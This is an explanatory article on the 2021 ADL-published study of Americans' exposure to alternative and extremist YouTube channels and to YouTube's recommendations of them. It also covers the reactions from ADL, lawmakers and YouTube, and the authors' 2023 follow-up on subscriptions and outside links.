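# The 2021 ADL study of extremist channels and recommendations on YouTube

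## How the 2021 study measured what people saw on YouTube

*Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube* (2021) is a study of how often Americans watched videos from far-right and related YouTube channels in 2020, and how often the site recommended such videos to them. Its authors are Annie Chen and Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College, Jason Reifler of the University of Exeter, and Ronald Robertson and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hatred, published it on 12 February 2021.

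ADL's Center for Technology and Society opened in 2017 and works on online hate and harassment. Since 2018 it has awarded Belfer Fellowships, funded by Robert Belfer's family, to academics who study the subject. ADL (2019) named Nyhan one of four new fellows, with a project on whether YouTube's algorithms were helping to radicalize viewers. The study's publisher therefore had a stake in the subject, though the authors describe all conclusions as their own. The Russell Sage Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the National Science Foundation also funded the work.

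### The worry about recommendations

YouTube sells advertising, so it earns more when people watch for longer. It describes the homepage and the "Up Next" panel beside the current video as the two main places where its software recommends videos. The top video in that panel plays automatically unless the viewer intervenes. In January 2018 Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, told a trade show that recommendations drove about 70% of all watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). That estimate covers everything on the site, so it indicates the software's influence on viewing in general but not on the viewing of extremist videos.

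Two months later, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci linked YouTube's recommendations to extremism in a *New York Times* essay, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". According to Nyhan, in *New WaPo*, the site began to suggest white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial after Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies in 2016. Tufekci wrote that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, described Tufekci's test as informal and unscientific, but noted that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation had reached similar conclusions. Critics came to use the term "rabbit hole" for the process in which recommendations lead viewers, step by step, to more extreme videos that they had not sought.

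YouTube responded in January 2019 by announcing that it would recommend less harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat, and less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules but don't. The change would affect under 1% of videos, and all of them would stay on the site. In June it banned videos that assert a group's superiority to justify discrimination. YouTube announced the ban in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, where it also reported that watch time of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States.

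By December, YouTube was citing a larger figure, an average drop of 70% in the time Americans spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports this figure, which compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with the start of the program, and lists more than 30 changes made since January. To decide what counted as borderline, YouTube collected up to nine outside evaluators' opinions on a video and trained software on their consensus.

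The 70% figure covers only "non-subscribed" recommendations. It excludes recommendations of borderline videos to a channel's own subscribers, which YouTube could continue making under its January announcement. No one outside the company had checked the figures against records of what people watched.

Such a check needs to link what YouTube recommended to a person, what that person then chose, and what they already believed. Researchers who collected recommendations with anonymous software could not see how YouTube tailored them to a viewer's history. Those who bought browsing logs could see what people watched but not what YouTube had recommended. Chen and colleagues set out to record both recommendations and viewing for the same people, and to link these records to a survey.

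### Who took part

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,000 American adults between 21 July and 22 September 2020. Half were a general sample, which YouGov matched and weighted to resemble the adult population. Because few people in such a sample watch fringe channels, the researchers added two groups more likely to do so: 1,000 people who used YouTube several times a day or more, and 1,000 who had scored in the top tenth on questions about racism and sexism in the 2018 Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, a large academic survey.

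| Group | Surveyed | Installed the extension | Mean age | White | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 2,000 | 614 | 50 | 70.3% | 28.8% |
| Frequent YouTube users | 1,000 | 219 | 41 | 54.5% | 25.5% |
| High resentment | 1,000 | 82 | 54 | 85.7% | 62.1% |

(Ages and percentages describe everyone surveyed in each group.)

The 915 people in the third column agreed to install a browser extension that recorded their browsing. About 31% of the general sample installed it, compared with 8% of the high-resentment group, so data were scarcest for the group the researchers most wanted to study. They used YouGov's weights to restore the three groups to their proper shares of the population. The published percentages are therefore weighted estimates rather than head counts, and in a sample this size a handful of very heavy viewers can change an average substantially.

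For the main comparison between viewers, the authors used racial resentment, a score that political scientists have used since the 1990s to measure hostile attitudes toward Black Americans. Respondents rate four statements on a five-point scale from agreement to disagreement, and the score is the average. It rises when respondents agree that Black people should work their way up without special favors, as Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans did, or that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. It also rises when respondents disagree that slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to leave the lower class, or that Black people have recently gotten less than they deserve. None of the statements is directly about dislike, so researchers infer hostility from respondents' views about effort, history and what people deserve.

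The researchers sorted people into thirds by their answers to a 2018 survey. This excluded the frequent YouTube users, who had not taken part in that survey. The advantage of using the older answers is that videos people watched in 2020 could not have influenced them, although videos watched before 2018 might have.

### What the extension recorded

The extension gathered two kinds of record. The first, browser history, is the browser's own log of pages visited, with the address and time of each. The extension copied this log when it was installed. Chrome keeps three months of history, so the earliest records date from 22 April 2020. The researchers obtained history from 859 of the 915 participants; others may have cleared it or switched it off. The histories covered an average of 131 days per person and 34.1 million page visits in total, after the researchers dropped repeat visits less than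 a second apart.

Much of that log predates the study, so participants could not have changed that earlier browsing because they were being observed. But the log records the addresses of pages and not their contents, and it is a poor guide to attention. If someone opens a video in one tab, opens a second page in another and then goes back to the video, the log does not record the return.

Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which tab was in front and saved copies of the YouTube pages on screen. It collected data from the day of installation until 21 October 2020, an average of 64 days per person. Participants visited video pages 535,438 times in that period, and the extension saved a copy of the page on 228,038 of those visits. The researchers extracted 4,071,364 recommendations from these copies, typically 20 per page. They could then compare the recommendations each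 person saw with the video that person opened next.

The saved pages cover about 43% of visits to videos. The researchers took recommendations only from the right-hand sidebar, so the count excludes homepage suggestions. They used the history data to count videos watched, and the activity data, which covers a shorter period, to count recommendations shown and followed.

The same team tested the instrument in a follow-up study, which it circulated in 2022 and published in 2023. That study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), covers a larger group of 1,181 participants, whom the team followed until the end of 2020. Where the two kinds of record overlapped in time, they agreed well, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 for the channels of interest. The researchers also found no discernible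 change in the share of time that participants spent on these channels after learning that the extension was running.

Neither record shows why YouTube recommended a given video, because the company keeps its algorithm private. The researchers also had no comparison group browsing without recommendations, so they could measure exposure but not amplification, which is the exposure a recommendation system adds beyond what viewers would have chosen themselves.

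### The two channel lists

The 2021 study classified videos as extreme based on the channels that posted them, using judgments of those channels by earlier researchers and monitoring groups.

The first list has 322 alternative channels, which the researchers regard as possible gateways to more extreme material. It combines channels from a 2018 report in which Becca Lewis described an "Alternative Influence Network," channels classed as "Intellectual Dark Web" or "alt-lite" in an audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, and channels that Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev had tagged as "anti-social justice warrior" or men's rights. The hosts include Steven Crowder, Candace Owens, Laura Loomer and Joe Rogan.

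The second list has 290 extremist channels that the sources had labeled white supremacist, alt-right or otherwise hateful, including those of Mike Cernovich, Faith Goldy and the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Ribeiro's team and Ledwich and Zaitsev supplied some of these too, as did the researcher Christopher Charles and ADL's Center on Extremism. The journalist Aaron Sankin supplied the most, from a list he had made by combining those of several monitoring groups with channels recommended on the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Channels that qualified for both lists went on the extremist one. YouTube had already removed many of the extremist channels, including Duke's, and participants came across only 56 of the 290, compared with 209 of the 322 alternative channels.

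The study's results depend heavily on its channel lists, which are open to several objections. One is that the lists label whole channels. Every video from a listed channel counts, however harmless, while an extreme video on an unlisted channel does not. In the follow-up data, for instance, a video on the ancient history of Ireland counts as extremist viewing because of the channel that posted it. The researchers acknowledged this limitation in 2021 and said they planned to examine individual videos. They also noted that studies of untrustworthy news sites share the limitation, since those rate whole websites. They later argued that there is little alternative to expert lists because YouTube has tens of millions of channels. Labeling whole channels can both overcount and undercount extreme videos, so it is hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low.

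The labels vary in rigor. Ledwich and Zaitsev's raters agreed on 94% of cases for "white identitarian" channels but on only 74% for "anti-social justice warrior" ones, the label used to build the alternative list. Charles started from the channel of the white nationalist Richard Spencer and followed links outward, keeping a channel if a sample of six videos contained at least one of 14 themes, which ranged from neo-Nazism to "conspiracies". Sankin called the compilation that matters most for the extremist list "less than scientific". Some of the results are debatable. For example, the extremist list includes PragerU, a producer of conservative educational videos, which many Americans would consider far less extreme than David Duke.

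Agreement between sources gives the study's channel lists some support. Chen and colleagues report that 36.2% of the extremist channels appeared on at least two source lists, and 77 of the alternative channels appeared on two or three. But this agreement helps less than it seems to, because most channels on each list still rest on a single source and the sources were not independent. Ribeiro's team drew some of its starting channels from Lewis's report.

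ADL's part in the lists is also a concern, because ADL published the study and helped define what it counted. Its center supplied 16 channels, at most 6% of the extremist list, and removing them would probably not change the results much unless they drew an unusually large share of the views. ADL had a wider indirect influence through Ribeiro's team, which also took starting channels from an ADL report on the alt-right and alt-lite and told its raters to read that report before distinguishing the two.

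The lists lean heavily to the political right. The authors acknowledged this in the follow-up, where they mentioned Islamic extremism as one of the forms their lists largely leave out. The study therefore has little bearing on whether YouTube promotes other kinds of extremism. The authors also withheld the full lists to avoid advertising the channels, and offered them privately to researchers and journalists. This choice is defensible, but it prevents ordinary readers from judging the borderline cases.

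Joe Rogan's podcast is the most important of those cases. In the follow-up data, Rogan's channel made up 21.8% of the time spent on alternative channels and 11.8% of visits to them. The share of visits is closer to what the 2021 study measured, since it counted videos rather than minutes. The channel appears on all three source lists, so its inclusion did not depend on one rater's judgment. Readers who think of Rogan as a mainstream entertainer will still want to discount the figures for alternative channels, but the channel does not affect the figures for extremist ones.

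### Who and what the sample missed

The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on desktop and laptop computers. Those browsers accounted for about two thirds of American desktop installations, but the extension could not record what people watched on their phones. Mobile devices accounted for 60% of YouTube watch time worldwide in early 2018, according to Think with Google, Google's marketing site. If people watch different things on their phones, or follow recommendations more readily there, the study could not have detected the difference.

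The volunteers were also younger, better educated and more Democratic than those who did not volunteer. In the follow-up, even after weighting, Democrats made up 51% of the people who installed the extension but 37% of all respondents, while people who said they had voted for Trump made up 19% of installers but 33% of all respondents. This shortage of conservatives probably lowers the estimated audience for right-wing channels. Heavy viewers of extremist videos may also be the least willing to let a university record their browsing. But the volunteers in 2021 reported using YouTube somewhat more than other respondents, which would raise the estimates.

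The 2021 study did not record which channels participants subscribed to, and this gap complicated the later argument more than any other. When a participant saw a recommendation for an extremist channel, the researchers could not tell whether YouTube was introducing the channel or showing the latest upload from one the person already followed. YouTube's claimed 70% reduction applied only to recommendations for channels people did not subscribe to, so the researchers could not directly confirm or refute it with the 2021 data. For the follow-up, the team partly solved this problem by checking the subscribe button on the saved pages.

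## What the report found and how ADL, lawmakers and YouTube read it

During the study, 22.1% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 9.2% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Chen and colleagues called this exposure "disturbingly common". About 85% of the people who watched an extremist channel also watched an alternative one. That overlap fits their idea that alternative channels can serve as gateways, but it doesn't show which kind of channel people watched first.

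In the study, 10.9% of participants accounted for 80.5% of the views of alternative channels, and 6.3% accounted for 79.8% of the views of extremist channels. Some concentration was inevitable, since nine in ten participants never watched an extremist channel.

### How much the viewers watched

Participants watched an average of 15.0 videos from alternative channels and 2.7 from extremist ones, counting people who watched none. The averages for viewers alone, 64.2 and 11.5 respectively, are harder to interpret because the report describes this group in two ways. In the summary, they are people who watched at least one video "of a given type", but in the body of the study, they are people who watched either type.

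The figure of 11.5 is an average over everyone who watched either an alternative or an extremist channel, and most of those people never opened an extremist-channel video. Dividing the average for all participants by the average for viewers gives the share of participants counted as viewers. That share is 23.5% for extremist channels (2.7 divided by 11.5) and 23.4% for alternative channels (15.0 divided by 64.2). Both match the share who watched either type, which is about 23.5% (22.1% plus 9.2%, minus the 7.8% who watched both).

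Dividing 2.7 by 9.2% gives an average of about 29 videos for people who did open one, two and a half times the figure in the summary. The same correction raises the figure for alternative channels only slightly, from 64 to about 68.

The error made viewers of extremist channels look less engaged than they were, so it weakened the report's own case. In a March 2021 *Washington Post* article, which Election Law Blog excerpted, Nyhan repeated the error, giving 11.5 as the average for people who had seen at least one extremist-channel video.

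### Who the viewers were

Viewing rose sharply with racial resentment, especially the viewing of extremist channels.

| Racial resentment in 2018 | Watched an alternative channel | Watched an extremist channel | Average alternative-channel videos | Average extremist-channel videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 13.1% | 1.3% | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Middle third | 13.0% | 5.9% | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Highest third | 19.4% | 14.7% | 20.6 | 5.8 |

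Among the people in this table, the highest third accounted for 93.7% of views of alternative channels and 95.1% of views of extremist ones. The report found no clear evidence that people with neutral or mixed views on race often watched either kind.

These percentages exclude everyone without a 2018 score, including the extra sample of frequent YouTube users. The authors left out this qualification in their summary, where they attributed more than 90% of all views to people high in racial resentment. Excluding these people matters most for alternative channels. Even the most resentful third was less likely to watch one (19.4%) than participants as a whole (22.1%), which is possible only if people without a score were more likely to watch. If the thirds were about equal in size, people with a score averaged about 7.5 alternative-channel videos, half the overall average.

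The researchers therefore had no data on the earlier racial views of much of the audience for alternative channels. Chen and colleagues report similar patterns using answers from the 2020 survey instead. That supports a general link between resentment and viewing, but they give no figures that would confirm the 90% for the whole sample.

### What YouTube recommended

While the extension was running, participants received an average of 142 recommendations for alternative channels and 23 for extremist ones. A typical page carries 20 recommendations, and across all the saved pages, 1.6% of recommendations led to alternative channels and 0.3% to extremist ones. The same channels made up larger shares of visits, at 2.8% and 0.4%.

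What participants saw depended heavily on the video they had open:

| Video being watched | Shown: alternative | Shown: extremist | Followed: alternative | Followed: extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative channel | 37.6% | 2.3% | 46.8% | 2.1% |
| Extremist channel | 14.3% | 29.3% | 11.4% | 44.3% |
| Any other channel | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

("Shown" columns give shares of all recommendations beside such videos. "Followed" columns give shares of only those recommendations that participants followed.)

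Someone watching an extremist channel would see about six recommendations for extremist channels on a page of 20, while someone watching a channel on neither list would see one such recommendation about every 50 pages.

The table gives limited support to the rabbit hole idea, which holds that viewers move from milder channels to more extreme ones. Viewers of alternative channels saw a recommendation for an extremist channel about once every two pages, far more often than viewers of unlisted channels did. But of the recommendations beside extremist-channel videos, 14.3% led to the milder alternative channels, and more than half led to channels on neither list.

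Only 6.6% of participants ever followed one of these recommendations to an alternative channel, and 2.1% followed one to an extremist channel. That 2.1% is about 19 of the 915 participants, so the 44.3% in the table reflects the choices of very few viewers. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the extension saved fewer than half of the video pages participants visited and recorded nothing on their phones.

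### The case that YouTube amplifies extremism

ADL (2021) announced the study under the headline "Despite Remediation Efforts, ADL Finds YouTube Still Amplifies Extremist Content". Jonathan Greenblatt, ADL's chief executive, said it was "far too easy" for people interested in such content to keep finding it. He wanted to hold companies accountable when their systems "actually amplify dangerous content that leads to violence". Rioters had attacked the US Capitol five weeks earlier, and ADL argued that the findings strengthened the case for removing violent extremist groups and the conspiracy theories that had fueled the attack.

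This reading is more persuasive than its critics sometimes allow, because it doesn't depend on YouTube converting people with neutral views. By the end of 2019, the company had announced more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline videos. In 2020, nearly a third of the recommendations beside extremist-channel videos still led to extremist channels. Many of the people who saw them were already hostile toward Black Americans, and the authors consider such people the most vulnerable to the videos' influence. More videos could harden their views or keep them watching longer. Chen and colleagues wrote that the recommendations may increase viewing among people who find the videos appealing, whether or not they subscribe.

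But ADL's announcement was selective. It said "a large number of users" had followed a recommendation to an alternative channel, when the figure was 6.6%. It also reported that people with cold feelings toward Jews were more likely to watch these channels. In that group, 25% had watched an alternative channel and 21% an extremist one, compared with 19% and 8% of other participants.

ADL left out the average number of videos watched, which showed the opposite pattern. People with warm feelings toward Jews watched an average of 16.9 alternative-channel videos, compared with 7.3 among people with cold feelings. For extremist channels, the averages were 3.6 and 1.6. Chen and colleagues suggested that pro-Israel hosts such as Ben Shapiro might explain the pattern for alternative channels, and they considered the link between viewing and feelings toward Jews less clear than the link with racial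 resentment. Only 5.4% of participants, about 50 people, were in the cold group, so neither comparison is very reliable.

On 3 March 2021 three Democratic leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021), Frank Pallone, Mike Doyle and Jan Schakowsky, wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, which owns YouTube. They cited the study and took the argument further, writing that YouTube was "effectively driving its users to more dangerous, extreme videos and channels". Their evidence included the claim that viewers of extremist channels followed recommendations to more extremist content "nearly 45 percent of the time".

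That claim rests on a misreading of the 44.3% in the table above, which is a share of the recommendations people followed and excludes times when a viewer followed none. Across the whole study, participants followed a recommendation only 18.9% of the time. If the same rate held for extremist-channel videos, viewers followed a recommendation to another such video after about 8% of those videos (44.3% of 18.9%).

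The committee leaders asked how much watch time "Up Next" recommendations had generated for the most-viewed extremist videos that YouTube had removed, and for the most-viewed borderline videos still on the site. These questions were better than the lawmakers' evidence, because answers would have helped to show how much of this viewing depended on recommendations. The lawmakers asked for a reply by 17 March. Google did not immediately comment on the letter, according to Engadget's *House Democrats ask YouTube to explain extremism policies*.

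Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, responded on the day ADL published the study. The Hill's *YouTube still pushing white supremacist videos* quotes her as saying that YouTube's "recommendation algorithms are pushing users to more extreme content". Eggerton, in *Rep. Nancy Pelosi*, credited the same statement to Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. That must be a mistake, because the person quoted mentions a bill "which I introduced with Rep. Tom Malinowski", and Eshoo, not Pelosi, introduced that bill.

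Eshoo questioned Pichai at a hearing on 25 March, and Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023) says the exchange brought the study national attention. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, *Disinformation Nation* (2023), Eshoo said ADL had found that YouTube amplifies extremism. Citing journalists and researchers, she added that people who watch an extremist video often receive recommendations for more, "slowly radicalizing the user". She then asked Pichai to answer yes or no on whether he would overhaul YouTube's core recommendation engine. Pichai replied that the company had already overhauled its recommendation systems substantially, and Eshoo cut him off when he tried to explain further.

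The study supports Eshoo's point about repeated recommendations but contains no evidence that they radicalized anyone. The researchers did not report whether participants' views changed after watching, and they found no clear evidence that YouTube frequently exposed people with neutral views to these channels. Nyhan's account was narrower than Eshoo's. As Lawfare summarized it when introducing a podcast interview, YouTube may not funnel all viewers toward extreme content, but it reliably recommends it to people already watching it.

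The difference matters less for the bill Eshoo was promoting. The bill concerned Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Eshoo (2021), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, explained that the bill would remove this protection when a platform's algorithm "is used to amplify or recommend content" directly relevant to certain civil rights or international terrorism cases. A court would not need proof that a recommendation had increased viewing. The study documented recommendations but did not examine whether any of the videos were relevant to such a case.

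### Why similar recommendations don't prove amplification

Almost any recommendation system would produce a high share of similar recommendations. Someone watching a cooking video will probably see more cooking videos in the sidebar. Chen and colleagues note that the sidebar tends to feature videos from the same channel, on similar subjects or with similar audiences. The 29.3% for extremist channels could include many recommendations for other videos from the channel being watched.

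The 2021 study could not distinguish recommendations that increased exposure to extremist videos from those that led people to videos they would have watched anyway. For example, someone who subscribes to an extremist channel and watches every new video might click on a recommendation for the latest one instead of going to the channel's page. Someone else might find one video through a link and watch a second only because YouTube recommended it. The extension records a recommendation shown and followed in both cases, but only the second recommendation increased exposure.

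Viewers did not follow recommendations in proportion to what they were shown, which suggests that their own preferences mattered. Next to videos from extremist channels, extremist channels made up 29.3% of the recommendations shown but 44.3% of those followed. Position in the list is unlikely to explain this, because recommendations for alternative and extremist channels rarely appeared at the top, where people click most. Viewers of other channels showed the opposite preference, with alternative channels making up 1.1% of the recommendations they saw and 0.3% of those they followed.

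Even people who already like extremist videos may watch more of them when YouTube recommends the next one. The study's findings are consistent with a large effect among existing viewers or almost none.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube told reporters that it had closed more than 235,000 channels in the previous quarter for breaking its rules on hate speech and harassment. For borderline content, it said its systems were "not widely recommending it to those not seeking it". The company also said that US views of this material from recommendations had fallen by over 70%, and that its systems often pointed people to authoritative sources.

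The claim about people "not seeking" such videos fits the study fairly well. Of the recommendations shown beside videos from unlisted channels, only about one in 90 led to an alternative channel and one in 1,000 to an extremist channel. The comparison is imperfect because someone watching an unlisted channel may still be looking for extremist material, but it gives little support to the idea that YouTube introduced large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremism.

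The number of closed channels is less informative because it does not show how many remained. Of the 612 channels on the study's two lists, 515 were still active in January 2021. Many of these may not have broken YouTube's rules, so the figure does not prove that YouTube failed to enforce them.

YouTube's 70% figure is harder to assess, partly because the company broadened it. The figure originally covered only watch time from non-subscribed recommendations. In its reply to the study, YouTube dropped that limit and referred to views instead of watch time. The House committee leaders broadened the figure further in their letter, describing a 70% fall in all watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation.

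Even the original claim is hard to compare with the study, because it was about changes during 2019 and the researchers had no data from before 2020. YouTube also judged individual videos rather than whole channels. A 70% fall could leave a small problem or a large one, depending on the starting level. Chen and colleagues concluded that YouTube's changes "did not eliminate the problem", which is true but does not contradict a claim to have reduced it.

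Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, kept a critical list of YouTube's replies to outside research and complained that the company often cited the 70% figure but had never released supporting data. The complaint is fair, because YouTube could have separated subscribed from non-subscribed recommendations in its own records.

YouTube later said it aimed to keep views of borderline videos from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%. This target is more useful than a percentage fall because it sets a limit on the remaining problem, although outsiders would still need the company's data to check it.

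Whether the high shares of recommendations beside alternative and extremist videos contradict YouTube's defense depends largely on who saw them. If most of those viewers already subscribed to the channels, the recommendations fell outside YouTube's original claim. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues returned to this question with better data and reported in 2023 that nonsubscribers rarely saw or followed recommendations to these channels.

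## The authors' 2023 paper on subscriptions and outside links

The evidence on nonsubscribers comes from the team's follow-up paper, published in *Science Advances* in August 2023. The researchers had released a preprint in April 2022, before peer review. The paper covers 1,181 participants, up from 915 in the 2021 study.

The 2023 paper mainly added information about subscriptions, which Chen and colleagues inferred from the subscribe button on the saved pages. They could not see anyone's full list of subscriptions, so a person who followed a channel but opened none of its videos during the study looks like a nonsubscriber.

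### Why the audience looked smaller

In the new data, 15.4% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched one from an extremist channel, down from 22.1% and 9.2% in the 2021 report. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because the older figures are above the upper margins of error for the new ones (17.5% and 7.5%). A shorter observation period is also unlikely to explain it, because the median participant took part for 133 days, about as long as the browser histories covered in 2021.

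The source of the data is a more likely reason. In 2021 Chen and colleagues counted videos in the browser's log, but for the 2023 paper they used only what the extension recorded after installation. Unlike the extension's record, the log can include videos that someone opened in a background tab and never looked at. The two studies also covered different months and sets of people.

In the paper's supplement, the authors report close correlations between the two kinds of record, but correlations can be high even if one method consistently counts more videos than the other. The authors do not discuss the 2021 figures there. The lower numbers probably better reflect what people had on screen, but nobody has shown how much of the gap each difference explains.

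### Subscribers and a few very heavy viewers

People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9% of views of alternative channels. The equivalent figures were 84.7% for extremist channels and about 62% for mainstream news channels, so the alternative and extremist audiences were more committed than the mainstream news audience.

Many people watched without subscribing, but they watched very little. Of those who saw an extremist-channel video, 51.7% watched one from an extremist channel they subscribed to. Nonsubscribers in this audience averaged 0.04 minutes a week on extremist channels, less than a minute over the whole study, while subscribers averaged 14.6 minutes a week. For alternative channels, the weekly averages were 0.2 minutes for nonsubscribers and 62.2 minutes for subscribers.

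These averages depend on a few people. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Those percentages of the 1,181 participants come to about 20 and 7 people, while the preprint's unweighted counts were 17 and 9, with five people in both groups. The heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent a median of 29 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 0.2 hours for all participants.

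The margin of error around the 0.6% runs from zero to 4.6%. A small minority almost certainly did most of the watching, but its exact size is very uncertain.

### Hostile sexism and racial resentment

The 2021 report emphasized racial resentment. The 2023 paper also used a hostile sexism score, which measures antagonism toward women by how much people agree, for example, that women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. Hostile sexism predicted viewing better than racial resentment did. Among the 851 participants with scores from 2018, each additional point on the five-point sexism scale was associated with roughly five times as much time on both kinds of channel, after adjusting for racial resentment, feelings toward Jews and demographic differences.

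Racial resentment predicted viewing when the researchers tested it without hostile sexism, but added almost nothing when they put both in the same model. People who score high on one usually score high on the other (the correlation is 0.84), and the sample included few heavy viewers, so the researchers had little chance of telling the two apart. The result therefore doesn't mean that the earlier emphasis on race was wrong.

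The results also weaken when the analysis adjusts for party. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues report that hostile sexism still predicted time spent on alternative channels and the number of extremist-channel videos watched. Its links with time on extremist channels and the number of alternative-channel videos watched were no longer statistically significant, and racial resentment now predicted the latter. They left party out of their main analysis because hostile attitudes may influence which party people choose, in which case adjusting for party would hide part of the effect. That choice is reasonable, but the supplementary results make the ranking of sexism above racial resentment less secure than the main results suggest.

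The predicted amounts are very uncertain too. For someone with the highest possible sexism score, the model predicts 383 minutes a week on alternative channels, with a range from 76 minutes to 32 hours.

### A test for rabbit holes

Critics had rarely said exactly what would count as a rabbit hole. Chen and colleagues proposed four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
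|---|---|---|
| The participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one being watched | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Sequences that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel made up 0.002% of visits and involved 1.0% of participants.

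The percentages of visits make the problem look small because they count every video participants opened, including music videos and cooking lessons. A comparison with the audience for extremist channels is more revealing. If 6.1% of participants watched an extremist channel and 1.0% reached one through such a sequence, about one in six viewers of these channels had this experience at least once. That fraction is rough because it is based on very few people, but it is much larger than 0.002%.

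The test favors the rabbit hole theory in some ways, since a single click is enough to qualify. One qualifying participant went from a *WIRED* video about the peoples of Middle-earth to one on ancient Ireland, posted by a channel on the extremist list. Another searched for the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza, watched a video from D'Souza's channel and followed a recommendation to PragerU. Neither case looks much like radicalization. A third fits the theory better. That participant watched a "Stop the Steal" video from an alternative channel, then followed a recommendation to an extremist channel's video alleging fraud in the 2020 election.

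The test also misses recommendations on the homepage and moves from a mild alternative channel to a much harsher one on the same list, and it could miss a gradual change over several months. Within single sessions, the researchers found no clear sign that people became more likely to watch alternative or extremist channels as they went on, even though 77% of viewing took place in sessions of at least 11 videos.

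### Who received the recommendations

About 6% of participants subscribed to an alternative channel, and they received 53.1% of all recommendations for alternative channels. The other 94% received the remaining 46.9%, so subscribers received about 18 times as many per person. Subscribers also accounted for 67.2% of the times someone followed such a recommendation.

This supports the claim that nonsubscribers rarely saw these recommendations, but nearly half of the recommendations still went to them, and for extremist channels the share was 55.3%. The shares were this high because there were so many nonsubscribers. The raw counts in Chen and colleagues' preprint average about 45 recommendations for alternative channels and five for extremist channels per nonsubscriber over the whole study, out of roughly 7,000 recommendations per participant.

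The effect of the subscriptions themselves is harder to determine. Subscribers also watched far more of these videos, and YouTube uses viewing history to choose recommendations, so viewing history probably explains some of the 18-fold difference.

In the 2023 paper, 47.9% of recommendations beside alternative-channel videos led to other alternative-channel videos, up from 37.6% in the 2021 report. For extremist channels, the equivalent share rose from 29.3% to 41.1%. The authors' conclusion was milder than in 2021, even though these increases seem to point the other way.

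The rise probably has more to do with how the shares were calculated than with changes on YouTube. The preprint gave much lower shares than the published paper, although both used the same 8,303,137 recommendations. The preprint's authors described their analyses as weighted to match the population, but several of their percentages match raw counts. For example, the preprint reports that 81% of views of extremist channels came from subscribers to the channel being watched, which matches the raw count of 4,198 out of 5,156. The published paper gives a weighted figure of 54.7%.

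| Result | Preprint, 2022 | Published paper, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative share of recommendations beside alternative-channel videos | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Extremist share of recommendations beside extremist-channel videos | 25.5% | 41.1% |
| Extremist-channel views from subscribers to that channel | 81% | 54.7% |
| Extremist-channel recommendations shown to subscribers to any extremist channel | 66.1% | 44.7% |

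The 2021 shares are close to the preprint's and may also be raw counts. Weighted figures are better in principle, but changes this large show how much the results depend on the weight given to a few people. The changes also weaken part of the authors' case, since the share of extremist-channel recommendations that went to subscribers fell from two thirds to less than half.

The conclusion could still become milder because these high shares describe what people saw when they were already watching such a channel, and those videos made up about 3.5% of all views. Recommendations for alternative and extremist channels were very rare beside all other videos. The new subscription data also showed that most viewing of these channels came from people who subscribed to such channels.

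### Links from outside YouTube

Viewers came to the video from a page on another site in 52.4% of alternative-channel views and 46.6% of extremist-channel views. This is roughly consistent with YouTube's statement that borderline videos get most of their views from other platforms that link to them.

However, outside pages also came before 41.7% of views of mainstream news channels and 41.1% of views of all remaining channels, so the difference for extremist channels was only about five percentage points. The extension could not record whether someone had clicked a link, so the researchers inferred it from the order of pages. A person who read Twitter and then typed in YouTube's address would look the same as one who followed a link from a tweet.

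"Alternative" social media sites came before 9.3% of extremist-channel views, a large share for sites with few users. The authors mention Gab and 4chan, which moderate posts lightly. But according to the supplement's list of sites, about two thirds of these referrals came from Twitchy, a conservative site that collects and comments on tweets, and very few came from Gab. The result therefore reflects the behavior of a partisan website's readers more than that of people who use fringe social networks.

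### A host more than a recruiter

Chen and colleagues concluded that recommendations played a "secondary role" in exposing people to these channels in 2020. They thought YouTube contributed more by hosting the videos, letting resentful viewers subscribe and helping the channels earn money from advertising, merchandise and donations. In the preprint, they suggested that this might be even more worrying than recommendations leading people to increasingly extreme videos.

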